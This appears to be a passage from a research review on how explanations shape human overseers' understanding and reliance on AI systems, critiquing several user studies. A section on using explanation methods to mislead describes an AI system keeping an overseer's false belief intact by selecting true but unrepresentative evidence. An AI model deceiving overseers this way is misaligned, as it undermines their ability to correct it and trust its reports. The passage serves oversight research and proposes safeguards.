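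The model's information about the user can be as simple as her statement that she is unfamiliar with gravitational waves, or it can be an organised record of what she has and has not understood. Without any such information, they argue, the model must guess what she needs or explain everything at length.

All of their examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess program detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and sets puzzles that lead her to a strategy no human has used. In another, a model that has learned a software project's whole history points out patterns its developers have missed. An overseer might benefit from a simpler explanation. If the radiologist asked why her tool had missed a bleed she "already taught it", the model could correct that belief, which no survey had covered.

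The model would need accurate information about itself, though. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little understanding of why they do well or badly, and may not detect, for example, that they handle long inputs poorly. They suggest that a user and a model could find this out together by trying out cases. Until someone has established the facts about a system, a conversational teacher could give a false account of it as fluently as a true one.

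Such a teacher is also hard to test. The user's replies shape the explanation, so no two people receive the same one, and experiments are difficult to repeat. Kim and colleagues consider it impossible to evaluate mental models directly, so they would have people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, or measure how well people do a task. To save money during development, they would use language models in place of users. This could overstate how much the explanations help people, since language models gained far more than people did from the explanations in Hong and Roth's study.

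Kim and colleagues did not test their proposal on users. A fair trial could compare two versions of the same model, only one of which keeps a representation of the user, with the same amount of conversation for each. Otherwise any benefit might come from longer conversations.

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a more rigid kind of explanatory dialogue, in which the user asks about a decision and the program gives an argument for it. Either side can then object, and the exchange continues until the user says that she understands. The program does not need a model of her beliefs in advance. Vasileiou and colleagues judged the approach promising after computer simulations and a user study involving a home robot that had lost its internet connection. The user can also understand a decision without agreeing to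 it, which suits an overseer, who may have to reject an output because she understands it.

### Using the same methods to mislead

A system that can work out which sentence will correct an overseer's mistaken belief can also work out which will preserve it. The developers of model reconciliation raise this objection. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, warn that an AI system able to change people's mental models could lie to them, and devote a chapter to obfuscation and deception. They compare the danger to social media advertising that targets users by their profiles, and argue that people would be more guarded if they knew a platform was profiling them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, formalize lying within the same framework.

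As a safeguard, the definition of model reconciliation allows only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction, a robot could give explanations it knows to be false. The restriction rules out lies, but a system can still mislead people with true statements.

The radiologist's case shows how. A vendor who wanted her to keep believing that the tool learns could show her a very faint bleed that it happened to catch. The tool catches only 10% of these, but she thinks a tool that had learned would catch half. By the same formula as before, her belief in the truth would fall from 0.20 to

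0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.42 ≈ 0.05.

The scan would be genuine and the reading correct, so checking each statement for accuracy would not reveal the deception, which is in the choice of scan.

The book recommends that designers build systems that understand people's values and mental models but do not exploit them to cause harm. An overseer has no obvious way to tell whether a particular system meets this goal.

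Kim and colleagues offer more practical replies. They recommend using conversational teaching while models are still mostly cooperative, and suggest that inspective methods may suit high-stakes work better, such as auditing a model for hidden aims. They also propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while altering its internal workings. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with the changes researchers can see inside it. The idea is appealing but speculative, and in practice overseers would rarely have the access or skill to try it.

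They also suggest having the model write a summary at the end of a conversation, mainly so that people can share and discuss it. Colleagues could check the summary for errors, but to detect a misleading selection they would also need to know what the model left out. In the radiologist's case, the hospital could require the vendor to show a random sample of the tool's readings alongside the chosen example. She would learn more slowly from the random sample than from a well-chosen miss, but the vendor could not use the sample to steer her.

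## Experiments with explanations of the system as a whole

Hardly any overseers have a program that chooses explanations for them one at a time. They are more likely to get the same introduction as their colleagues before they start work, such as a video or a short course. It might explain how the system works, warn about its limitations, or describe which kinds of case it gets wrong. In experiments so far, telling people which kinds of case a system gets wrong has helped more than explaining how it works or showing that it is fallible, but only on some tasks.

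Todd Kulesza and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind in 2012 and 2013, when they taught people how a music recommender works. People with more complete mental models worked with the recommender more effectively, according to Cabrera, Perer and Hong in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues report in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) that the teaching gave people more accurate mental models and made them more satisfied with the recommendations. Unlike a listener, who soon knows whether she likes a song, an overseer often can't tell whether an output is wrong, and feeling more satisfied with it may make her check it less.

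### How a writing assistant works

Rismani and colleagues tested whether this kind of teaching helps people catch a system's errors. They had 48 people write a cover letter for a customer service job in a lab. Participants had 15 minutes and could ask for five more. When they pressed the Tab key, a writing assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. Two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake, which the researchers had instructed a language model to insert.

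Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it works. The longer video explained, for example, that a large language model generates a set of suggestions, that the assistant filters these before showing any, and that the text already in the letter affects what it suggests next. The short video was meant to give people a functional mental model, and the long one was meant to give them a structural model as well. The researchers predicted that viewers of the long video would accept fewer faulty suggestions and write letters with fewer errors.

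Viewers of the long video scored higher on three questions about how the assistant worked. But their letters had more errors per word, as counted by the proofreading program Grammarly, a fairly large difference (*d* = 0.67, or two thirds of a standard deviation). They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how many they accepted or how much they edited them. Researchers who rated the letters for relevance, clarity and tone found no significant differences either.

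Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem competent, so people trusted it more than they should have. Viewers of the long video did rate the assistant as easier to use, but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for testing five such ratings. Alternatively, these viewers may have been tired or distracted after watching a video twice as long. They did worse than the other group on one very easy question, whether the assistant relies on AI, and the researchers think the longer video may be part of the reason. People too inattentive to read a question properly could also have missed spelling mistakes. A nine-minute video that covered only how to use the assistant would have been a better comparison.

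The evidence for harm is also weak. With 24 people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from about 0.1 to 1.25, so the true effect could be tiny. The paper reports a one-sided test, which is the wrong choice for a result that contradicts the prediction, but a two-sided test on the same figures still gives a *p*-value of about 0.025. The researchers added the tests of accepted suggestions afterwards to explore why the letters differed, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. In one of these tests, the share of accepted suggestions that were faulty did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.084).

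In a pilot study with eight people, the difference in that same share was in the opposite direction. Of the suggestions that pilot participants accepted, 22% were faulty in the group that learned only how to use the assistant and 11% in the group that also learned how it works. Eight people are too few to establish anything, but the researchers evidently thought the result informative, because they used it to decide how many participants to recruit. Since the direction changed between the pilot and the main study, the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

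The group that watched the short video also had more native English speakers (16 of 24) than the group that watched the long one (10 of 24). Grammarly counts every mistake in a letter, including those that participants made themselves, so this imbalance could have produced some of the difference. Rismani and colleagues checked whether native language affected the acceptance of faulty suggestions and found no significant effect. They do not report the same check for the Grammarly counts, where native language matters more.

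Even a solid result would be weak evidence about targeted explanations, because the researchers did not choose the content of the long video to correct a belief. They recruited people who knew little about writing assistants, but did not ask what they expected an assistant's mistakes to look like. Participants also didn't need to know about language models to find the mistakes, since a careful reader could see them. The useful fact would have been that two in five suggestions contain an error, but participants largely discovered this themselves. In interviews, most said they had noticed the errors.

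The study is therefore a reason to be cautious about general lessons on how AI works. Being told a single fact about the mechanism might still help someone who has that fact wrong, as the radiologist does.

### The limitations of a skin-lesion classifier

An introduction can also warn people that a system is fallible. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning on 418 people chosen to represent the UK population. Participants saw the output of an AI system that estimates whether a skin lesion is melanoma. Each of the 15 cases showed a photograph of the lesion, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

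Beforehand, each person had received one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the AI was confident
- two examples in which it was unconfident
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph slightly can greatly change the AI's output, although the lesion is the same

The last of these was the disclosure of limitations. Participants who read it seem to have taken it in, since they scored higher than the others on questions that tested this. Ventura and colleagues then measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's real performance. They used six benchmarks for real performance, including the AI's accuracy across the 15 cases that the participant saw.

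Only the disclosure of limitations had even a partly consistent effect. People who received it differed in calibration from people who saw no examples, but their trust ratings differed significantly on only three of the six benchmarks, and their accuracy estimates on four. The two groups did not differ on a general questionnaire about trust in the AI once the researchers controlled for how trusting people were to begin with.

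Oddly, people who had learned about the AI's limitations trusted it more. They rated their trust at about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for people who had seen no examples, and their estimates of its accuracy were higher by a similar amount. Perhaps the candour reassured them. It is hard to say which group was better calibrated, because every group's average trust rating was statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy its participants had encountered.

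It is also doubtful that the demonstration caused the difference. People who saw it had also seen two examples, which the comparison group had not. People who saw the same kinds of example but no demonstration are a better comparison, and their ratings were only about two points lower, which could easily be chance.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encounter matter more than what they hear beforehand. On average, the introductions explained about 3% of the variance in case-by-case calibration. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and which set they saw explained 31% of the variance for trust and 33% for accuracy estimates.

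But those larger figures do not show that people learned from the cases. Suppose everyone rated the AI at 70, regardless of the cases they saw. Those who saw a set where it was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and those who saw a set where it was right 50% of the time would be off by 20 points. The set would explain all of the variance in calibration even though nobody had learned anything from the cases. If everyone had instead tracked the AI's accuracy perfectly, there would be no variance in calibration for the sets to explain. The ratings themselves are a better guide to whether people noticed a difference between sets, and the sets explained only 6–7% of the variance in them.

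Participants had little chance to learn, because they never found out which lesions were cancerous and could judge a prediction only by how plausible it looked. This probably explains why their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. The experiment does not show what would happen if people received feedback.

People also had no way to act on the warning. Someone looking at a single photograph can't tell whether a slight rotation would have changed the AI's score, so she doesn't know whether to trust this prediction less than the next. She could test this if the app let her rotate the photograph and run the AI again. Participants did not diagnose any lesions, so the experiment cannot show whether the introductions would have affected anyone's decisions.

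### Descriptions of a system's failures

Cabrera and colleagues propose telling people directly which kinds of case an AI gets wrong, using statements they call *behaviour descriptions*, such as "The model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They recommend keeping these descriptions few and simple, and making sure that people can act on them. Descriptions can protect people until developers fix a failure, which may be difficult because retraining a neural network to remove one failure can introduce others, and the necessary data may be expensive.

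The experiment had 225 participants and three tasks. For each task, some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw those answers plus a description whenever a case was of a kind the AI often got wrong. Each participant judged 30 cases. The researchers made up the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five cases of one difficult kind, and one of five cases of another.

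| Task | Difficult cases | Overall accuracy with descriptions | Accuracy on difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher than for people working alone | No significant difference |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
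| Naming birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | Higher than for people working alone | Higher than with the AI alone, for woodpeckers only |

The woodpecker experiment is the best evidence that a description of an AI system can help an overseer. People who worked alone could tell the two species apart fairly well. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse, because they accepted its wrong answers. Those who also saw the description avoided this, because they already knew enough to correct the AI and only needed to be told when to do so.

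With the hotel reviews, people lacked that knowledge. Those who saw descriptions did no better on the difficult reviews, and their overall gain came from ordinary ones, where they relied more on the AI. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions did not make clear what to do. Reviews could only be genuine or fake, so when the AI is right 20% of the time, someone who always gives the opposite answer will be right 80% of the time. Apparently few people worked this out. A more useful description might have been "For reviews like this one, the opposite of the AI's answer is usually right."

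Both gains in overall accuracy are relative to people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with descriptions than with the AI but no descriptions on any of the tasks, so most of the benefit may have come from having an AI at all. The researchers had also told everyone that the AI was 90% accurate, when it was right on 22 of the 30 cases, or 73%. The descriptions therefore partly corrected a false impression that the experiment had created, and might help less when people start with an accurate figure.

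People who received descriptions and those who did not gave similar answers when asked how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was and whether they would use it again.

### Learning where people rely on an AI wrongly

A description wastes people's time if they already know when to ignore the AI. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore begin by recording what people do without training. In their main experiment, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. In the first stage, 25 people did this alone and then with an AI's help, and the researchers recorded each time someone pressed a button to use the AI's answer.

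A program then looks for groups of similar cases in which people could do better by relying on the AI more, or less. The gain from teaching a rule about a group *N* is

gain(*N*) = Σ [loss when people rely as they do now − loss when they follow the rule],

where the sum is over all the cases in *N* and the loss can simply be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

Suppose a group contains 100 photographs of empty roads at night, and the AI is right on 85 of them and people on 70. If people now use the AI's answer on a random 20% of the photographs, they get about 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 70 = 73 right. Following the rule "use the AI here" would raise this to 85, a gain of 12. If they already use the AI's answer 95% of the time, they get about 84 right, and the rule would gain them less than 1. The rule is therefore worth teaching only in the first case, even though the AI is equally accurate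 in both.

Next, a language model describes the group in words. The program searches for photographs outside the group that fit the description and photographs inside the group that fit it badly. The language model then revises the description to account for them. In one example, the first version mentioned a highway at night in various kinds of weather. In response to a photograph of a busy city street at night, the model added that the road was clear of traffic.

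People learn the rules in short lessons. They judge a photograph, find out whether they and the AI were right, then read the rule and see more photographs from the same group. They repeat the lesson later if they got the photograph wrong. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people had to work out and describe the groups themselves, and only half of them did so accurately.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on the traffic-light task, with about 50 people in each group, and on multiple-choice exam questions, with GPT-3.5 as the AI. Some people also saw the rules on screen as recommendations while they worked.

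| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI, after lessons and with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with the AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with the AI, after practice without rules | 80.4% | Not tested |

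For traffic lights, the lessons raised people's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without lessons, a difference that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This is a respectable result because everyone, including the comparison group, had read a card giving the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of photograph.

The group that practised without rules is a more demanding comparison. These people also judged photographs and learned whether they and the AI were right, but a different program chose their photographs, and it looked only for the AI's errors without considering how people relied on it. Their accuracy was 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no training. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the rules themselves helped.

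That doesn't follow, because the two trained groups differed by only 2.2 points. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, lessons with rules could be anywhere from 1.5 points worse than practice alone to 6 points better. Practice with feedback may account for much of the gain. This is unfortunate, because the comparison comes close to testing whether it helps to find out how people behave before deciding what to teach them.

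The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already showed people when an answer was uncertain. They also point to the wide gap in accuracy between people and the AI. Someone who gets about half the questions right gains by overruling the AI only on the kinds of questions it gets right less than half the time.

### Why the exam lessons failed

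Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated this failure in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They first asked whether language models have failure patterns worth teaching, and judged each group of questions by two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of the model's errors that fall in the group. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. If a model makes 100 errors, and 30 of them are among its 80 answers about linear equations, that group has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 30/50, or 0.6.

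The researchers counted a group of questions as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one question in three wrong. GPT-3.5 had many such groups in the exam questions, so the lessons did not fail for lack of error patterns to teach. All the mathematics subjects qualified, as did two health subjects that contained 37% of the model's errors on health questions.

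On a set of school mathematics problems sorted into 49 skills, GPT-3.5 had five groups worth teaching, which contained 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which contained 11%. An overseer who learned that group would have had no warning of the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors. Both models are now old, but if more capable models continue to fail in more scattered ways, overseers will gain less from a list of topics to avoid, at least for tasks like these.

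The descriptions of the patterns were also poor. Stringham and colleagues compared the output of several automatic methods with the known patterns, using a language model to score each match from 1 to 5. Mozannar and colleagues' method scored 2.4 for the mathematics subjects and 2.7 for the health subjects, where 2 is a weak match and 3 a moderate one. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored 4.5 and 3.5. The people in the exam experiment may well have learned rules that did not describe the AI's failures accurately.

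Even so, Stringham and colleagues found a benefit when they taught the same descriptions and instead measured how well people anticipated the AI's failures. Twenty people said whether they would use the AI on each of 20 exam questions, learned the descriptions, and went through the questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people improved, and the average improvement was large (*d* = 0.88).

This result is promising, but the study's design limits how much it shows. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after online workers gave many careless answers in a pilot. There was no control group, so participants may have improved partly because they were seeing the questions a second time. They may also have become more suspicious of the AI in general, which would raise their scores if the AI was wrong on many of the questions, even if they were no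 better at telling when it was wrong.

The averages also obscure large drops in some subjects. People's accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% in elementary mathematics, but it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that did not clearly fit them. A description of a failure is only useful if people can recognise the cases it covers, which is easy for "images of woodpeckers" but may not be for a description of a kind of reasoning.

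Stringham and colleagues argue that researchers should measure whether people can anticipate the AI's failures, because the accuracy of their final answers may not reflect what they learned. A person may know that the AI is probably wrong and still accept its answer because she has no better one. This is a fair point, but a correct suspicion helps an overseer only if she can act on it, for instance by ordering another scan.

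### How close these explanations come to being targeted

None of the experiments compared these kinds of explanation with one another, and their tasks differ too much to rank the explanations by effect. The explanations can be compared by how the researchers chose their content.

| Explanation | How researchers chose its content | What they found out first about the audience | Whether it identifies outputs to check |
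|---|---|---|---|
| Long video, Rismani and colleagues | From how the assistant works | That people knew little about such assistants | No |
| Disclosure of limitations, Ventura and colleagues | From a weakness of the classifier | Nothing that affected the content | No |
| Behaviour descriptions, Cabrera and colleagues | From kinds of case that AI systems tend to get wrong | Nothing that affected the content | Yes |
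| Learned rules for traffic lights, Mozannar and colleagues | From cases where a rule would improve people's decisions | When people used the AI's answer | Yes |

The learned rules come closest to a targeted explanation. Like the ranking of gaps in the coding-agent example, the method prioritizes mistakes that people actually make and that affect their decisions. But it identifies these mistakes from people's behavior and doesn't measure their beliefs. If people ignore the AI too often at night, the method can't show whether they think the AI performs poorly in the dark or simply trust their own eyes more.

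That may not matter for some purposes. The radiologist's records would show that she accepts too many clear readings of the base of the skull, and a program could produce the rule "Check this region yourself" from them without anyone interviewing her. If she followed it, she would catch more bleeds while still believing that the tool learns.

But she has a reason not to follow it. She knows the tool used to miss these bleeds and thinks she has since taught it to find them. A rule drawn from last year's scans, or a notice that the tool finds only 40% of small bleeds in this region, would look out of date to her. She would also make the same mistake with the next failure she noticed. To prevent this, someone has to find out what she believes and correct it.

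Correcting the belief that correcting reports changes the tool would not be enough for a colleague who had never noticed the missed bleeds, because he would not know where to look. One short message could help both radiologists by saying that this release misses many small bleeds near the base of the skull and that correcting reports does not change it. The vendor can find the failure by testing the tool, but would probably think to include the point about the mechanism only after talking to radiologists.

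## Experiments with explanations of single outputs

Most explanations that overseers see explain a single output. A tool may highlight words in a document or colour a patch of a scan, and a chatbot may write a paragraph of reasons under its answer. Software generates these explanations for each new case, usually without any information about what the reader believes, so they are generic even though their content changes.

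### Accepting more answers, right and wrong

Early experiments seemed to show that such explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping in the studies they reviewed. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's answers would have raised their accuracy, and using the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

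Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. After each case, the workers learned whether they had been right. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted passages in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

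The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 89% with the AI's confidence alone and 88% when the software also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations made people about five points more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see those errors for themselves.

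The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer, either always or only when the AI's confidence was low. Explaining it only when confidence was low made people agree with the AI less often in those cases, but it did not make them more accurate.

### Reasons for and against an answer

Language models can argue both for and against almost any answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether such arguments help people judge answers they cannot easily check themselves. The participants were high school graduates, who judged answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. Each person saw eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

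Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four saw the answer along with either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. Different models wrote the summaries and the arguments.

The first, second and last columns of figures below come from the study. *False trust* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The values of *d′* and *c* are calculated from the acceptance rates using signal detection theory.

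| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

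Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures do not support this. People who read traces and people who read both sides had nearly the same *d′* (0.57 and 0.54), and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The groups differed in their criterion for accepting an answer, with trace readers accepting about seven percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers.

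The two-sided group and the people who read the summary both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the group that saw the answer alone, although the paper also states that only the two-sided group did. Traces did not persuade people to accept more wrong answers, since the rate was 54% with or without them. The one-sided argument fits the paper's description of a persuasive explanation better, because it raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about four.

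The group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust, at 47.3%. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants' limited knowledge. This group accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones, so withholding explanations would not have protected them from false trust.

The two-sided group's stricter criterion would be safer where accepting a wrong answer is very harmful. But if 90% of the answers were right, and rejecting a right answer were as harmful as accepting a wrong one, the acceptance rates in the table imply that trace readers would judge 72% of answers correctly and the two-sided group 66%.

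These differences are uncertain because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The largest difference in *d′* is 0.42, between people who saw a trace and people who saw only the answer. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.1 to 0.9, even assuming that every judgment is independent. The experiment is too small to show that any of the explanations improved sensitivity.

Traces did so well even though people are poor at working out which steps of a trace mattered. This may be because a muddled trace can warn people not to trust an answer, even if they cannot follow the trace. When participants rated a trace as unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgments were correct.

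More detail can also make an overseer too suspicious, at least when the overseer is an AI system. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customers' reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of the steps behind them. The models caught nearly every planted error, but the most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations that came without an account and 96% of those with the most elaborate account. For two Claude Opus models, the rate of wrongful rejections barely changed. The models were always shown the review that exposed the error, which made the errors easier to catch than most that a human overseer faces.

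### Sources and contradictions

Readers can check an answer against its sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared sources with explanations in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from a supposed AI system that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

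| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Without help, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, which makes *d′* negative. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

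Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68% back to 77%, which undid most of the reduction.

The sources in this experiment were better than many that overseers will get. The researchers found them to be real, relevant and generally accurate, whereas Seymour and colleagues watched one student trust a link to a page on a different subject. Even so, 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but did not open any. People who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question. People chose whether to open sources, so the difference may partly reflect how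 careful they were.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the wrong answer about Brazil said "yes", then gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so other features of those three questions may account for some of the gap.

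### The feeling of understanding

Explanations can also make people feel they understand something when they do not. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) call this an illusion of understanding in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), people without technical training tried to work out how an AI system behaves in general from explanations of single predictions. They rated their understanding of the system lower once they had to use that understanding to answer questions.

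The experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues shows how this kind of illusion could weaken oversight. When the AI was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised people's average confidence in their own answer from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7. Their rating of how well the AI had justified its answer rose from 2.8 to 5.5. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%, although asking one might have exposed the error.

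Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 57% of the reasoning traces, even though the traces came from the model that had produced the answers and another model wrote the arguments afterwards. Evidently, a fluent argument for an answer seemed to explain how the AI reached it better than the text the AI had generated before answering.

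Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. This seems right if it means the explanation should connect to what the recipient already thinks. But they also warn that people may follow a flawed output simply because its explanation does not conflict with their mental model, and an explanation would have to contradict the radiologist's mental model to help her.

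### The same explanation for different readers

Springer and Whittaker examined how the effect of an explanation depends on what people expect. Their system, the E-meter, rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is by adding up weights for individual words. People wrote about a recent emotional experience while a dial showed the rating. Some also saw each word coloured according to its contribution. The task suits a study of trust because the writers know how they felt and can judge the rating.

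In interviews, some students who saw only the dial could not tell what it was responding to. One suspected that it picked up their tone of voice or moved at random. The coloured words cleared up much of this confusion. But after seeing the colours, another student began to doubt their nearly correct assumption that the program compared the numbers of positive and negative words.

A second study with 41 online workers put figures on the pattern. Let *g* be the gap between a person's own rating of their writing and the E-meter's rating as they understood it. The fitted equations for how accurate people thought the E-meter was are

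7.0 − 1.7*g* with the dial only, and 5.6 − 0.7*g* with the coloured words.

The colours lowered the E-meter's perceived accuracy from 7.0 to 5.6 when it agreed with the writer (*g* = 0), and raised it from about 1.8 to 3.5 when it was three points off. Perceived accuracy correlated strongly with the gap among people who saw only the dial (*r* = −0.90), but weakly among those who saw the colours (*r* = −0.18).

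The colours made people worse at judging the program's rating of their own text. They reassured people whose text it had rated wrongly and unsettled those whose text it had rated correctly. But the colours also exposed a real weakness in the program. When one person wrote "I was not thrilled", the program counted "thrilled" as very positive. Someone who lost confidence in the program after noticing this may have been right about it in general, even if its rating of their own text was accurate.

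The study was small, and *g* measures surprise at a rating, not what a person believed beforehand. The evidence linking surprise to earlier beliefs comes mainly from the interviews and written comments.

A designer could try to predict what the reader will think. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, did this for a task in which people choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. The researchers first recorded what people chose without help and trained a simple model to predict their choices. Each explanation compared the AI's suggestion with the predicted choice. For Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

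The analysis covered 628 people. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with one kind of help, then five more alone. The table shows the share of the last five questions they got right, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

| Help with the 14 middle questions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation of the AI's suggestion | 39% |
| Comparison with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
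| Comparison with the person's own earlier choice | 43% |
| Comparison with the predicted choice | 47% |

People who saw the comparison with the predicted choice learned significantly more than those who saw the ordinary explanation (*d* = 0.35), and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. This is among the best evidence that building an explanation around what people are likely to think helps. However, the fairest test of that idea is against the random comparison, which differed only in how the software chose the alternative. The gain over it was six points and only marginally significant. The comparison with people who had no help is also slightly too favourable, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% only from the groups that used the AI.

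The explanations corrected beliefs about exercise, not about the AI. They would also have been of little use against the AI's mistakes. When the researchers made the AI err, they had it suggest the wrong exercise that people were already most likely to choose, so the explanation supported that choice.

### Averages over many experiments

The newest meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is more favourable to explanations. AI agents searched for experiments on people working with generative AI and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average, and the gain was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

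The reported advantage for explanations is a larger gain over people working alone. If the AI is better than the person, an explanation can produce such a gain merely by persuading her to accept more answers. Bansal and colleagues found this weakness in earlier work, and Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains where the AI alone was stronger than the person. In the 171 results that include the AI's performance alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The advantage for explanations also comes from comparing different experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as exploratory because they tested many features and could not separate their effects.

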